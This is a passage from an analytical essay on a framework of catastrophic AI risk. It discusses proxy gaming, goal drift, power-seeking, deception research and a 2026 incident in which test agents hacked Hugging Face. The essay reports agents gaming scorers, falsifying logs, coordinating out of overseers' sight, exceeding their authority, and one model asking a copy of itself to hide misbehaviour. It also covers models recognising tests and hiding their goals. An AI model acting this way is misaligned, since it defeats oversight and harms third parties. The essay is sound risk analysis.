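| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

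Proxy gaming is therefore well established, and it can spoil the tests that people use to judge how dangerous a model is. Whether it would lead to catastrophe is much less certain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a capable language model would misunderstand its instructions so badly. He asked GPT-4o, which is far from the best model, whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

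This shows that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if a harmful shortcut were available. Hendrycks and colleagues had pointed out that sociopaths understand morality without always acting on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably understand the rules it broke. But Thorstad is right that the known examples are far less serious than Russell's, and cheating on a coding test doesn't show that a model would hurt people to get a better score.

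### Goal drift

A system that starts with a good goal might not keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues call their discussion of this the most speculative part of the chapter.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* emphasizes "intrinsification", in which an agent starts to want for its own sake something it previously wanted only as a means. People, for example, learn to want money because it buys things they enjoy. Their brains gradually associate money with that enjoyment, until some people want more of it even with nothing in particular to spend it on.

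Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding some behaviors and not others. Suppose an agent usually earns its reward after getting more computing power. Training might then strengthen its tendency to gather computing power, and the agent might keep doing so when it no longer helped with the task. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this requires agents that keep adapting after training, which they expect because people will want agents to improve on the job. Agents might also copy one another's goals, or competition might favor some goals over others.

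Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, looked for early signs of this. They gave each AI agent a simulated investment fund to manage and a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received messages that pushed it toward a competing goal without ordering it to change course, such as complaints from employees about the fund's direction or a news story praising a more profitable competitor.

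They measured drift by comparing each agent with one that had the same goal but faced no such pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the undisturbed agent invests in line with the goal, and $\phi_e$ is the share for the agent under pressure, then

$$\text{drift}=\phi_b-\phi_e,$$

or zero if the agent under pressure did better. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

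All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for over 100,000 tokens (chunks of text, typically shorter than a word).

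Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A human fund manager who received many complaints about emissions might also reconsider a vague instruction to make money, and it's not obvious that an AI should be less willing to do so.

Another part of the experiment came closer to intrinsification. The agents first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making profits to pay for greener investments later, and then return to their original one. They drifted more after spending longer on the temporary goal. But Arike and colleagues also found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the text got longer. If an agent keeps buying oil stocks because it bought them before, it has formed something more like a habit than a new desire.

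The models in this experiment were also old by 2026 standards, and none of them changed internally during the test. So there is decent evidence that agents can wander from their instructions during a long task, but the idea that they will permanently acquire new goals is still conjecture.

### Power-seeking

People can usually stop an AI with the wrong goal while it is weaker than they are, so it is much more dangerous if it tries to become stronger.

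Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI might seek power even if nobody gave it that goal, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which OpenAI trained AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to build shelters, although their only reward was for staying hidden. This shows that training can produce useful intermediate goals that nobody asked for, but building a shelter in a game is very different from seeking power over people.

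They adapted their argument from Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI and reduced it to three premises, which they call "plausible but not certain".

One premise is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. The premise depends on agents being feasible and more useful than systems that only answer questions, and by 2026 it was hard to dispute.

Another premise is that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones that still look attractive to deploy. This is easy to accept, since almost anything is easier to build imperfectly. It matters only if a company either misses an agent's flaws or, under pressure, judges them small enough to tolerate.

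The remaining premise is that some of these imperfect agents will deliberately seek power over people. This requires much more than imperfection. The agent must be able to plan, power must help it reach its goal, and it must care too little about people to hold back. Thorstad objects that a system could be imperfect just by valuing green tea slightly too much. The argument works only if the hard-to-avoid flaws are serious enough to make an agent seek power at people's expense.

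Carlsmith's own argument, which Thorstad sets out, has six premises. It adds that powerful agents will become feasible by 2070, that their power-seeking will grow until it disempowers all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that power-seeking "could" lead to human disempowerment. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the chance that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. Someone who gave each of the six an 80% chance would put the whole argument at about 26%, which would still be an alarming chance of existential catastrophe. Three premises at 80% would come to 51%, so leaving premises out can make an argument seem more likely to hold.

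### Would most agents want power?

The premise about seeking power relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Things such as survival and resources are useful for a wide range of goals, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them.

J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

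Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely random. If she faces a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, so convergence doesn't help us predict her choice. It helps more when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and must either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next. If every ranking of the prizes is equally likely, the first has a one in five chance of being her favorite, so she waits with a probability of 80%. Even with random desires, she is therefore more likely to choose an action that leaves her more choices later.

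They also make her likely to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and choose freely between prizes $a$ and $b$, or change them so that she will choose $a$. Two of the three possible endings involve keeping her desires, so if she is equally likely to rank the endings in any order, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

But an agent that tends to keep its options open may still risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to risk her life. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the part about preserving desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem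 for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answered Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad with a partial defense of the claim that artificial agents will pursue power by default. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that randomly chosen goals favor power in several such senses, but also that in some choices nobody can say which option an agent with random goals is more likely to prefer.

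For example, suppose an agent must choose between two ways to influence which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50% and leaves each of the others with a one-in-six chance. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first, so that it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because the first would give that outcome only a one-in-three chance. So we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

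Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wanted, whatever that was. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than about one surrounded by powerful rivals.

A simple model shows what else matters. Let an agent's best possible outcome be worth 1 and its worst 0. It expects $v$ if it cooperates with people. If it tries to seize power, it succeeds with probability $p$ and gets $1-c$, where $c$ is how much it minds the harm to people. If it fails, it gets 0. It does better to try when

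$$p(1-c)>v.$$

An agent that doesn't care about people and expects only 0.1 from cooperating would try if its chance of success were above 10%. An agent that expects 0.9 and has $c=0.2$ would never try, even if success were certain. So a little concern for people can be enough to deter an agent that expects to get most of what it wants by cooperating. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily obliterating their competitors, perhaps because they care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

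The model also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that ambitious goals and weak supervision are especially dangerous together. Cooperation does less to satisfy an ambitious goal, and weak supervision makes an attempt to go rogue more likely to succeed.

The objections succeed against the claim that we should expect nearly any intelligent agent to seek power, but they are much weaker evidence that AI is safe. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so training could make power-seeking less likely than it is for Sia, or more likely if it rewards agents for overcoming obstacles. Gallow thinks it will take empirical work to find out.

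So far, that work has found little sign of general power-seeking. METR considers systematic power-seeking more worrying than the cheating it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks OpenAI would probably have detected such power-seeking. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exceeded their authority, and so did GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026. But an agent can do that because it is careless or fixated on a task, without seeking power over people, so deliberate power-seeking on a dangerous scale remains a conjecture.

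### Deception

Watching for early signs that an AI has the wrong goals fails if the AI hides those signs. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people are monitoring it, then pursues its own goals once they stop or once it is powerful enough to evade them. To do this, the system needs to know that it is an AI under evaluation and work out that good behavior will earn it more freedom.

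The paper's early examples fall well short of this. In one, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its performance through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Training had rewarded whatever looked right on camera, which explains the behavior without supposing that the arm had any idea of an observer. In another, CICERO, a Meta system from 2022, misled its allies in the board game Diplomacy. Winning strategies in Diplomacy often involve betraying allies, so CICERO's lies were at least useful for the task its developers had set.

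Arike and colleagues cite later, more troubling evidence from two 2024 experiments. In one, models given a strong goal in their instructions pursued it covertly and hid their true capabilities. In the other, Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly even though researchers had not given it such a goal.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, then tried to train the behavior away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they reported that training reduced how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often reasoned that they were being evaluated and took fewer covert actions when they did so, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the test.

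This makes good test results harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of the models that reach a final test secretly have dangerous goals, and safe models pass 99% of the time. If dangerous models are bad at hiding their goals and pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If they can recognize the test and hide their goals well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass reduces it only to 9.6%.

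For much the same reason, METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's problems were so easy to see. The model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it also tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR thought the visibility of these problems suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

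This makes sense, but it means that both good and bad behavior can be grounds for concern. Evaluators need evidence besides a model's behavior in tests to tell an honest model from a carefully deceptive one. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to keep suspicious thoughts out of their written reasoning, since this gives the models less incentive to hide their intentions there. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also calls for outsiders to analyze a developer's internal incidents and assess whether its training could be suppressing evidence of something worse.

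There is now good evidence that models can deceive people and sometimes recognize when they are being tested. No one has shown that a model is waiting for a chance to seize power. But a successful treacherous turn would produce no evidence until it happened, so the lack of an example is only mildly reassuring.

### How close were AI systems to going rogue in 2026?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anybody's knowledge or permission. The report examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do this.

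METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but didn't have the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. METR didn't claim that any agent had started such a deployment. Its independence was limited because any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant.

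Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures that would mostly make such a deployment less likely or easier to stop. They want companies not to let AI pursue open-ended goals in the real world, such as making as much money as possible, until research shows this is safe. They also want companies to keep AI out of critical infrastructure and anywhere else that switching it off would be extremely disruptive. Cloud providers would be legally liable if they helped rogue AIs survive on their computers. The most ambitious proposal is for the United States, Britain, China and other countries to set up an international off-switch that could quickly shut down AI systems everywhere.

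"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends technical research on making models honest, understanding what happens inside them, removing hidden functions, and strengthening the AI systems that supervise other AIs. The last of these directly addresses proxy gaming, because a model can exploit a weakness in its supervisor as it would in any other proxy.

An off-switch works only if people notice the problem and still control the hardware. It would work best against a small, fragile deployment, the only kind METR considered plausible in early 2026. METR expected AI systems to become capable of much more robust deployments within months.

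## How does the framework handle disasters that cross categories?

A company might be slow to switch off a rogue AI because its staff had missed the warning signs, its managers were afraid of losing customers to a rival, or both. That disaster could involve three of the four categories at once. Hendrycks and colleagues give three main examples of such combinations in a short section near the end of their paper.

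### Three chains

The simplest chain begins with a race between companies. One of them spends less on information security, and one of its AI systems leaks. Somebody who wants to cause harm gets hold of the system and uses it. The race has made an organizational failure more likely, which in turn has made malicious use more likely.

In another chain of events, an AI race and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake improvements in general capabilities for safety work. The team's company builds more capable models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. Competitors feel more pressure to hurry, and eventually someone releases a very powerful system and loses control of it.

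This chain contains a loop, so a small mistake can have large effects. Suppose one company drops a month of safety testing, and each company answers any cut by its rival with a cut half as large. The rival drops half a month, the first company drops another quarter, and so on. In total they lose

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\dots=2\text{ months}.$$

If each cut were 90% as large as the last, they would lose ten months. It would also be hard to say who was responsible, since nearly every cut would be a response to an earlier one.

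In the last chain, competition leads armies to build AI weapons that are more powerful and more autonomous. Losing control of these weapons would be deadlier, whether or not the race makes it more likely. An AI with a 1% chance of escaping control is much more dangerous if it runs missiles than if it drafts invoices. A treaty that kept AI out of certain weapons could therefore reduce the danger without making any AI easier to control.

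All three chains start with racing, the risk that Hendrycks and colleagues put first, but elsewhere the paper mentions other starting points. Fear of terrorism could lead a government to set up intense surveillance, which might help a totalitarian regime entrench itself. People who lost their jobs to AI might release dangerous agents in revenge. A rogue AI might offer advanced weapons to a weaker country in return for protection, which could start an unplanned arms race.

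"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" connects catastrophes to harms that are already happening, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. For example, a cyberattack could start a war, and manipulation could weaken a democracy until somebody overthrows it for good. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people who ignore these smaller harms will get used to them and "drift into danger". These connections are a good reason not to treat present and future risks as rivals for attention, but a weaker reason to fund any particular project, because almost every social problem could lead to catastrophe through enough uncertain steps.

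### The five stories

The fictional stories in the Overview also cross categories. The table below classifies each one by its first cause, the conditions that let the disaster happen and the final harm.

| Story (and its chapter) | First cause | Enabling conditions | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism (malicious use) | Organizational: a startup shares a biology model with approved researchers, and the full model leaks | Extremists who had tried for years to make a virus but lacked the skill; no safeguards on the leaked model | Malicious use: an engineered virus kills millions |
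| Automated warfare (AI race) | AI race: armies fear a surprise attack and automate retaliation | Systems that nobody can interpret quickly; a malfunction that causes a false alarm | Accident: a war devastates both sides |
| Autonomous economy (AI race) | AI race: companies automate to keep up with rivals | Competition that favors deceptive AIs; people who have lost the skills to manage without them | Rogue AI: systems pursue their own goals and people can't switch them off |
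| Weak safety culture (organizational risks) | Organizational: executives overrule their chief risk officer | Competitors who do even less; an agreement that keeps the officer quiet | Malicious use: terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets |
| Treacherous turn (rogue AIs) | Internal: an AI acquires the goal of preserving itself during training | A company that trusts its tests; users who depend on the AI too much to shut it down | Rogue AI: the system harms or kills people who get in its way |

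Four of the five stories mix categories, and the one about weak safety culture involves three. Only the story about the treacherous turn stays within one category. The company in that story uses the latest techniques and a large set of tests, and it retrains the AI whenever the AI fails one. But this teaches the AI to pass the tests. If relying so heavily on tests counts as bad management, all five stories mix categories.

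Some of these codings are debatable. The extremists wanted a virus long before the startup's model leaked, so malicious intent came first. The autonomous economy scenario begins with people letting AI write their emails for convenience, and competition becomes a factor only later.

In both the bioterrorism story and the story about weak safety culture, a company lets out a dangerous model and people use it to kill or try to kill. The first story is in the chapter on malicious use, which matches its final harm, and the second is in the chapter on organizational risks, which matches its first cause. In the story about weak safety culture, a hacker has already used the company's AI to attack a bank and nearly succeeded. The company blocks that kind of help and carries on. When the risk officer later asks for a delay, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time, which is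 how NASA reasoned about the space shuttle's O-rings. These details let a reader see where somebody should have stepped in, but they would be a distraction in a story about the terrorists.

### What a proximate cause can tell us

In the bioterrorism story, the proximate cause of the pandemic is the extremists' decision to release a virus. Knowing this helps in an emergency, because the police need to find the extremists and can't undo the leak. It also matters afterwards, because a court would treat a deliberate attack differently from an accident.

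Classifying a disaster by its proximate cause doesn't establish how likely the attack would have been without the leak, whether the leak would have been easier to prevent, or how much responsibility the startup bears. Two disasters with the same proximate cause can also need different remedies. If extremists stole one model from a careless company and downloaded another that its developer had deliberately published, better security would help only in the first case.

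It can also be hard to identify the proximate cause, the one closest to the harm. In the story about automated warfare, a missile is the direct cause of the deaths. Before that come an order to retaliate, a false alarm, a decision to automate and a rivalry between countries. Competition usually harms people by leading somebody to do something else, so an AI race is almost never a proximate cause in the literal sense. It makes more sense to treat the race as a point where governments could interrupt the chain of events.

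### Who is to blame for a leak?

It's difficult to divide a disaster among its causes, as an example with invented numbers for the first chain shows. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of having weak security, or 30% if it's in a race. Thieves steal its model 20% of the time if security is weak and 2% of the time if it's strong. If they steal the model, they carry out an attack 10% of the time.

If $w$ is the chance of weak security, the chance of an attack is

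$$P=\bigl[0.20w+0.02(1-w)\bigr]\times 0.10.$$

With the race, $w=0.30$ and $P$ is 0.74%. Without it, $w=0.10$ and $P$ is 0.38%. Here is what happens if somebody makes one change and leaves everything else alone:

| Change | Chance of an attack | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74% | 0% |
| End the race | 0.38% | 49% |
| Guarantee strong security | 0.20% | 73% |
| Remove everyone who would attack | 0% | 100% |

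The shares in the last column add up to 222% because people can often prevent the same attack in more than one way, and it then counts toward more than one row. The 49% therefore does not mean that racing causes about half of the risk and that security and attackers account for the other half.

The benefit of each measure also depends on which others are already in place. If the company has guaranteed strong security, ending the race doesn't lower the risk any further in this model, because the race raises the risk only by weakening security. If the race has already ended, guaranteeing strong security lowers the risk by 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.54.

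One way to make the shares add up to 100% is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the benefit of each change over every possible order of the changes. Strong security comes first in two of the six orders here and removes 0.54 points each time. In one order it comes after the end of the race but before the removal of the attackers, and it removes 0.18 points. In the other three it comes after the removal of the attackers and removes nothing. The average is 0.21 points, or 28% of the total risk. The same method attributes 16% to the race and 55% to the attackers (the missing 1% is due to rounding).

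This method divides responsibility fairly, but it's a bad way to choose a policy, because a government that could do only one thing would still remove 73% of the risk by guaranteeing strong security. Removing attackers would eliminate all of the risk, but that is little help because nobody knows how to do it.

The best remedy also depends on who is acting. If five companies each independently face the risk above, the chance of at least one attack is about 3.6%. If one company makes its own security strong, this falls only to 3.1%, while ending the race would lower it to 1.9%. A rule that guaranteed strong security at all five would lower it to 1.0%. So a company's security team and a government could sensibly start at different ends of the same chain.

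The example covers only one chain of events, which makes some remedies look less valuable than they are. Ending the race would also leave more time to learn how to control AI. Strong security could stop a rogue AI from copying itself to another company's computers, as well as keeping out thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that their proposed international off-switch would require AI providers to know who their customers are, which would also make it harder for criminals to use AI.

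### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 when they were supposed to be taking a test, and no person had told them to attack the company.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account of the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

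The test was ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into software through one particular weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model, and nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the test's creators, around 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

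Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other on a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

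OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, but this was only part of the explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

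### Misuse, racing, bad management or a rogue AI?

Malicious use is the easiest category to rule out because it requires a person who intends harm. Fortune reported that, according to OpenAI, even the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. The incident was harder for the victim to distinguish from malicious use, because the agents used stolen credentials and some gave harmful files innocent descriptions.

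Even so, a remedy for malicious use might have stopped them. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but they think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident also showed what a criminal might do with similar agents, which is an argument for restricting who can use them.

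The evidence for racing is much weaker. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage in the system that supplied their software, and OpenAI approved new experiments just three days later. A company with no competitors might have waited longer, but OpenAI's staff may simply have thought they had fixed the problem. None of the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer was about competition, so their report can't establish whether it played a part. Hacking tests at other AI companies also reached real targets that year, which suggests a common cause. That could be the race, or the fact that the companies build similar agents and test them in similar ways.

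If racing was the main problem, the remedy is a rule that applies to every company. A regulator could require any company that has an outage like this one to stop until outsiders have checked its systems. No company would then fall behind its competitors by being careful.

The evidence of an organizational failure is strong. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had already gained administrator access to the software system on June 26 and were leaving messages for each other there. After the outage, OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given agents this access, and switched to a clean copy of the system. It approved the new experiments the next day. OpenAI had removed the old messages, but the new agents could still write to one another, and they were exchanging messages within 24 hours of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied.

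Other details support the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings that its models were getting out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already canceled them. OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but hadn't applied them where it ran its most dangerous tests.

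The organizational remedies are fairly ordinary. OpenAI could isolate its agents properly, monitor them as closely as it monitors its customers, and remove impossible tasks from its tests. It could also authorize someone to keep experiments paused until the cause of an outage is clear.

But bad management doesn't explain why so many agents took part. When the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Their written reasoning often shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and continued anyway, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which did.

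Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries. All the fake entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, meant to fool the automated scorer. They found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, though they warn that they may have missed more serious cases.

This is proxy gaming on a large scale, which points to rogue AI. It is less like the story about a treacherous turn, in which the AI tries to survive, because many of the agents at OpenAI took risks that could end their own runs or ruin their own chances when the results would help the group. Some also had odd limits. When one agent asked the others for permission to email a researcher from a hacked account, another refused because that would be manipulating a real person, though they were willing to keep using the hacked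 account's computer.

The agents tried to gain more access than they needed for the test. Of the 100 whose motives the AI system classified, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared computer systems. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted this kind of power-seeking. But these agents wanted a good score, and when Hugging Face locked them out, some waited or reported that they had lost access. Their power-seeking is worrying, but minor compared with an attempt to take control from people.

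If the agents' goals were the main problem, better security won't be enough. Developers would also have to train agents to stop and say so when a task is impossible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

The attack belongs under rogue AIs if disasters are sorted by proximate cause, because the agents, not a person, chose to carry it out. The organizational failures were probably easier to correct. As with the leaked model, any one of several changes might have prevented most of the harm, so it makes little sense to divide the blame by percentage between the agents and OpenAI.

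OpenAI seems to agree that both were at fault. It called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI's plan has four parts: more secure research systems, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, more work on alignment, and a central team process for responding to incidents. Three of these are mainly organizational and one is aimed at rogue AI. None would do much about a race, which OpenAI couldn't end by itself.

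The available evidence may make the agents look more important than they were. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important without an explanation. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how it handled the incident. As a result, we know much more about what hundreds of agents wrote to each other than about why OpenAI's staff restarted the tests.

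The analysis might have had the opposite effect. The three people had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the agents' point of view too readily. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior had been malicious and deceptive.

The investigators also couldn't examine how the agents came to behave this way. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they were so quick to help each other. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders should find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior. If they had, the attack would have begun with a training decision that people made months earlier.

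## Do the four categories divide the risks well?

Two careful readers could put the attack on Hugging Face in different categories, each with good evidence. Real events are messy, so this isn't a serious fault in the framework. It would be a bigger problem if readers couldn't agree on where to put the hazards that Hendrycks and colleagues describe in general terms.

### Would another reader sort the hazards the same way?

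The chapter on malicious use includes harms that nobody intends. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that the public might come to rely completely on "fact-checking" AIs to decide what is true, even if those AIs work exactly as promised. They also worry that AI systems could lock in moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Dependence on fact-checkers looks much more like enfeeblement, which is in the chapter on racing, and unnoticed moral mistakes look more like accidents.

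Some of the hazards in the chapter on racing could equally count as malicious use. According to the chapter, cyberattacks are a worry partly because AI would put them within reach of more people, which is also a main reason to worry about bioterrorism. The chapter also warns that military leaders might ignore the laws of war and blame the violations on their automated weapons. A leader who did this would be deliberately misusing AI, whether or not there was a race.

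The section on natural selection overlaps with the chapter on rogue AIs, since it ends with the same systems, AIs that deceive people and prevent anyone from deactivating them. The two accounts differ only in whether this behavior arises because companies keep copying whatever sells best or because a single system learns the wrong goal.

A hazard can also belong to three categories at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a military that automates its research on biological weapons because it fears losing a war, and then leaks a deadly pathogen. They discuss this under the AI race, which fits the motive. But the leak would also be an organizational failure, and developing the pathogen as a weapon would be malicious use.

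The CAIS texts themselves put the same example in two categories. The chapter on racing argues that social media companies adopt addictive algorithms because companies that refuse lose users to those that don't. In *Risks from AI Overview Summary*, a forum version of the condensed text on the CAIS website, the same kind of algorithm is an example of proxy gaming, which falls under rogue AIs. Both descriptions are right, since competition explains why a company wants people to keep scrolling, and proxy gaming explains why an algorithm with that target promotes posts that make them angry.

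The best defence of the overlap between the categories is that they are causes, and a disaster can have several. Hendrycks and colleagues clearly expected this, since they call autonomous weapons a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophes from malicious use, accidents and loss of control. On this view, no classification by cause could remove the overlap. But the categories also serve as chapters, and each hazard is covered mainly in one of them. A reader who wants to know what to do about criminal hackers will look under malicious use and find no section on them.

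### How the MIT repository sorts the same hazards

The AI Risk Repository, which a group at MIT runs, offers a second opinion. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository*. It sorts them into seven domains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines. Going by those definitions, several hazards would move:

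| Hazard | Category in the Overview | Domain in the Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Malicious actors |
| Propaganda and surveillance | Malicious use | Malicious actors |
| Concentration of power | Malicious use | Socioeconomic and environmental |
| Cyberattacks | AI race | Malicious actors |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | AI race | Malicious actors |
| Enfeeblement | AI race | Human-computer interaction |
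| Selection pressures among AIs | AI race | AI system safety, as a multi-agent risk |
| AIs that pursue their own goals | Rogue AIs | AI system safety |

Most of these differences don't show that either scheme is wrong, because the Repository's domains mostly describe kinds of harm. But both schemes have a category for malicious people, and these categories differ in what they include. The Repository also has a subdomain for competition between developers or states, but none for accidents inside organizations.

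The Repository separately codes each risk by its cause, using a simplified version of Yampolskiy's grid. The codes record whether a person's or an AI's decision causes the risk, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after deployment.

Using these definitions, coders would presumably label malicious use as human and intentional, and rogue AIs as AI and intentional. They would label organizational accidents as human and unintentional, along with most racing, since competitors choose to hurry without wanting a disaster. Entity and intent therefore can't separate racing from organizational accidents. Timing can't either, because both can do harm before or after deployment.

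One actual record suggests the match is worse than this. PromptRiskDB's *Bioterrorism*, a third-party copy of the Repository's entry for that part of the Overview, has the codes AI, intentional and post-deployment. The first code, which names the cause, is surprising because terrorists would decide to carry out the attack. It may reflect the grammar of the sentence quoted in the record, in which AIs "facilitate the creation of novel bioweapons". A single record can't show how the other codes line up with the four categories, but this one shows that people can agree to call something malicious use and still disagree about who causes it.

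The codes also depend heavily on individual judgment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) says that a single author has coded each update since the second version. It also says that a risk with several causes is coded "Other", which is an honest way to handle overlap but hides which causes were involved.

### Are racing and weak organizations really sources of risk?

A race is almost never the immediate cause of harm, so someone could object that racing and weak organizations are only conditions that make the other risks worse. On this view, listing all four together is like listing "bad weather" beside "car crashes" and "plane crashes".

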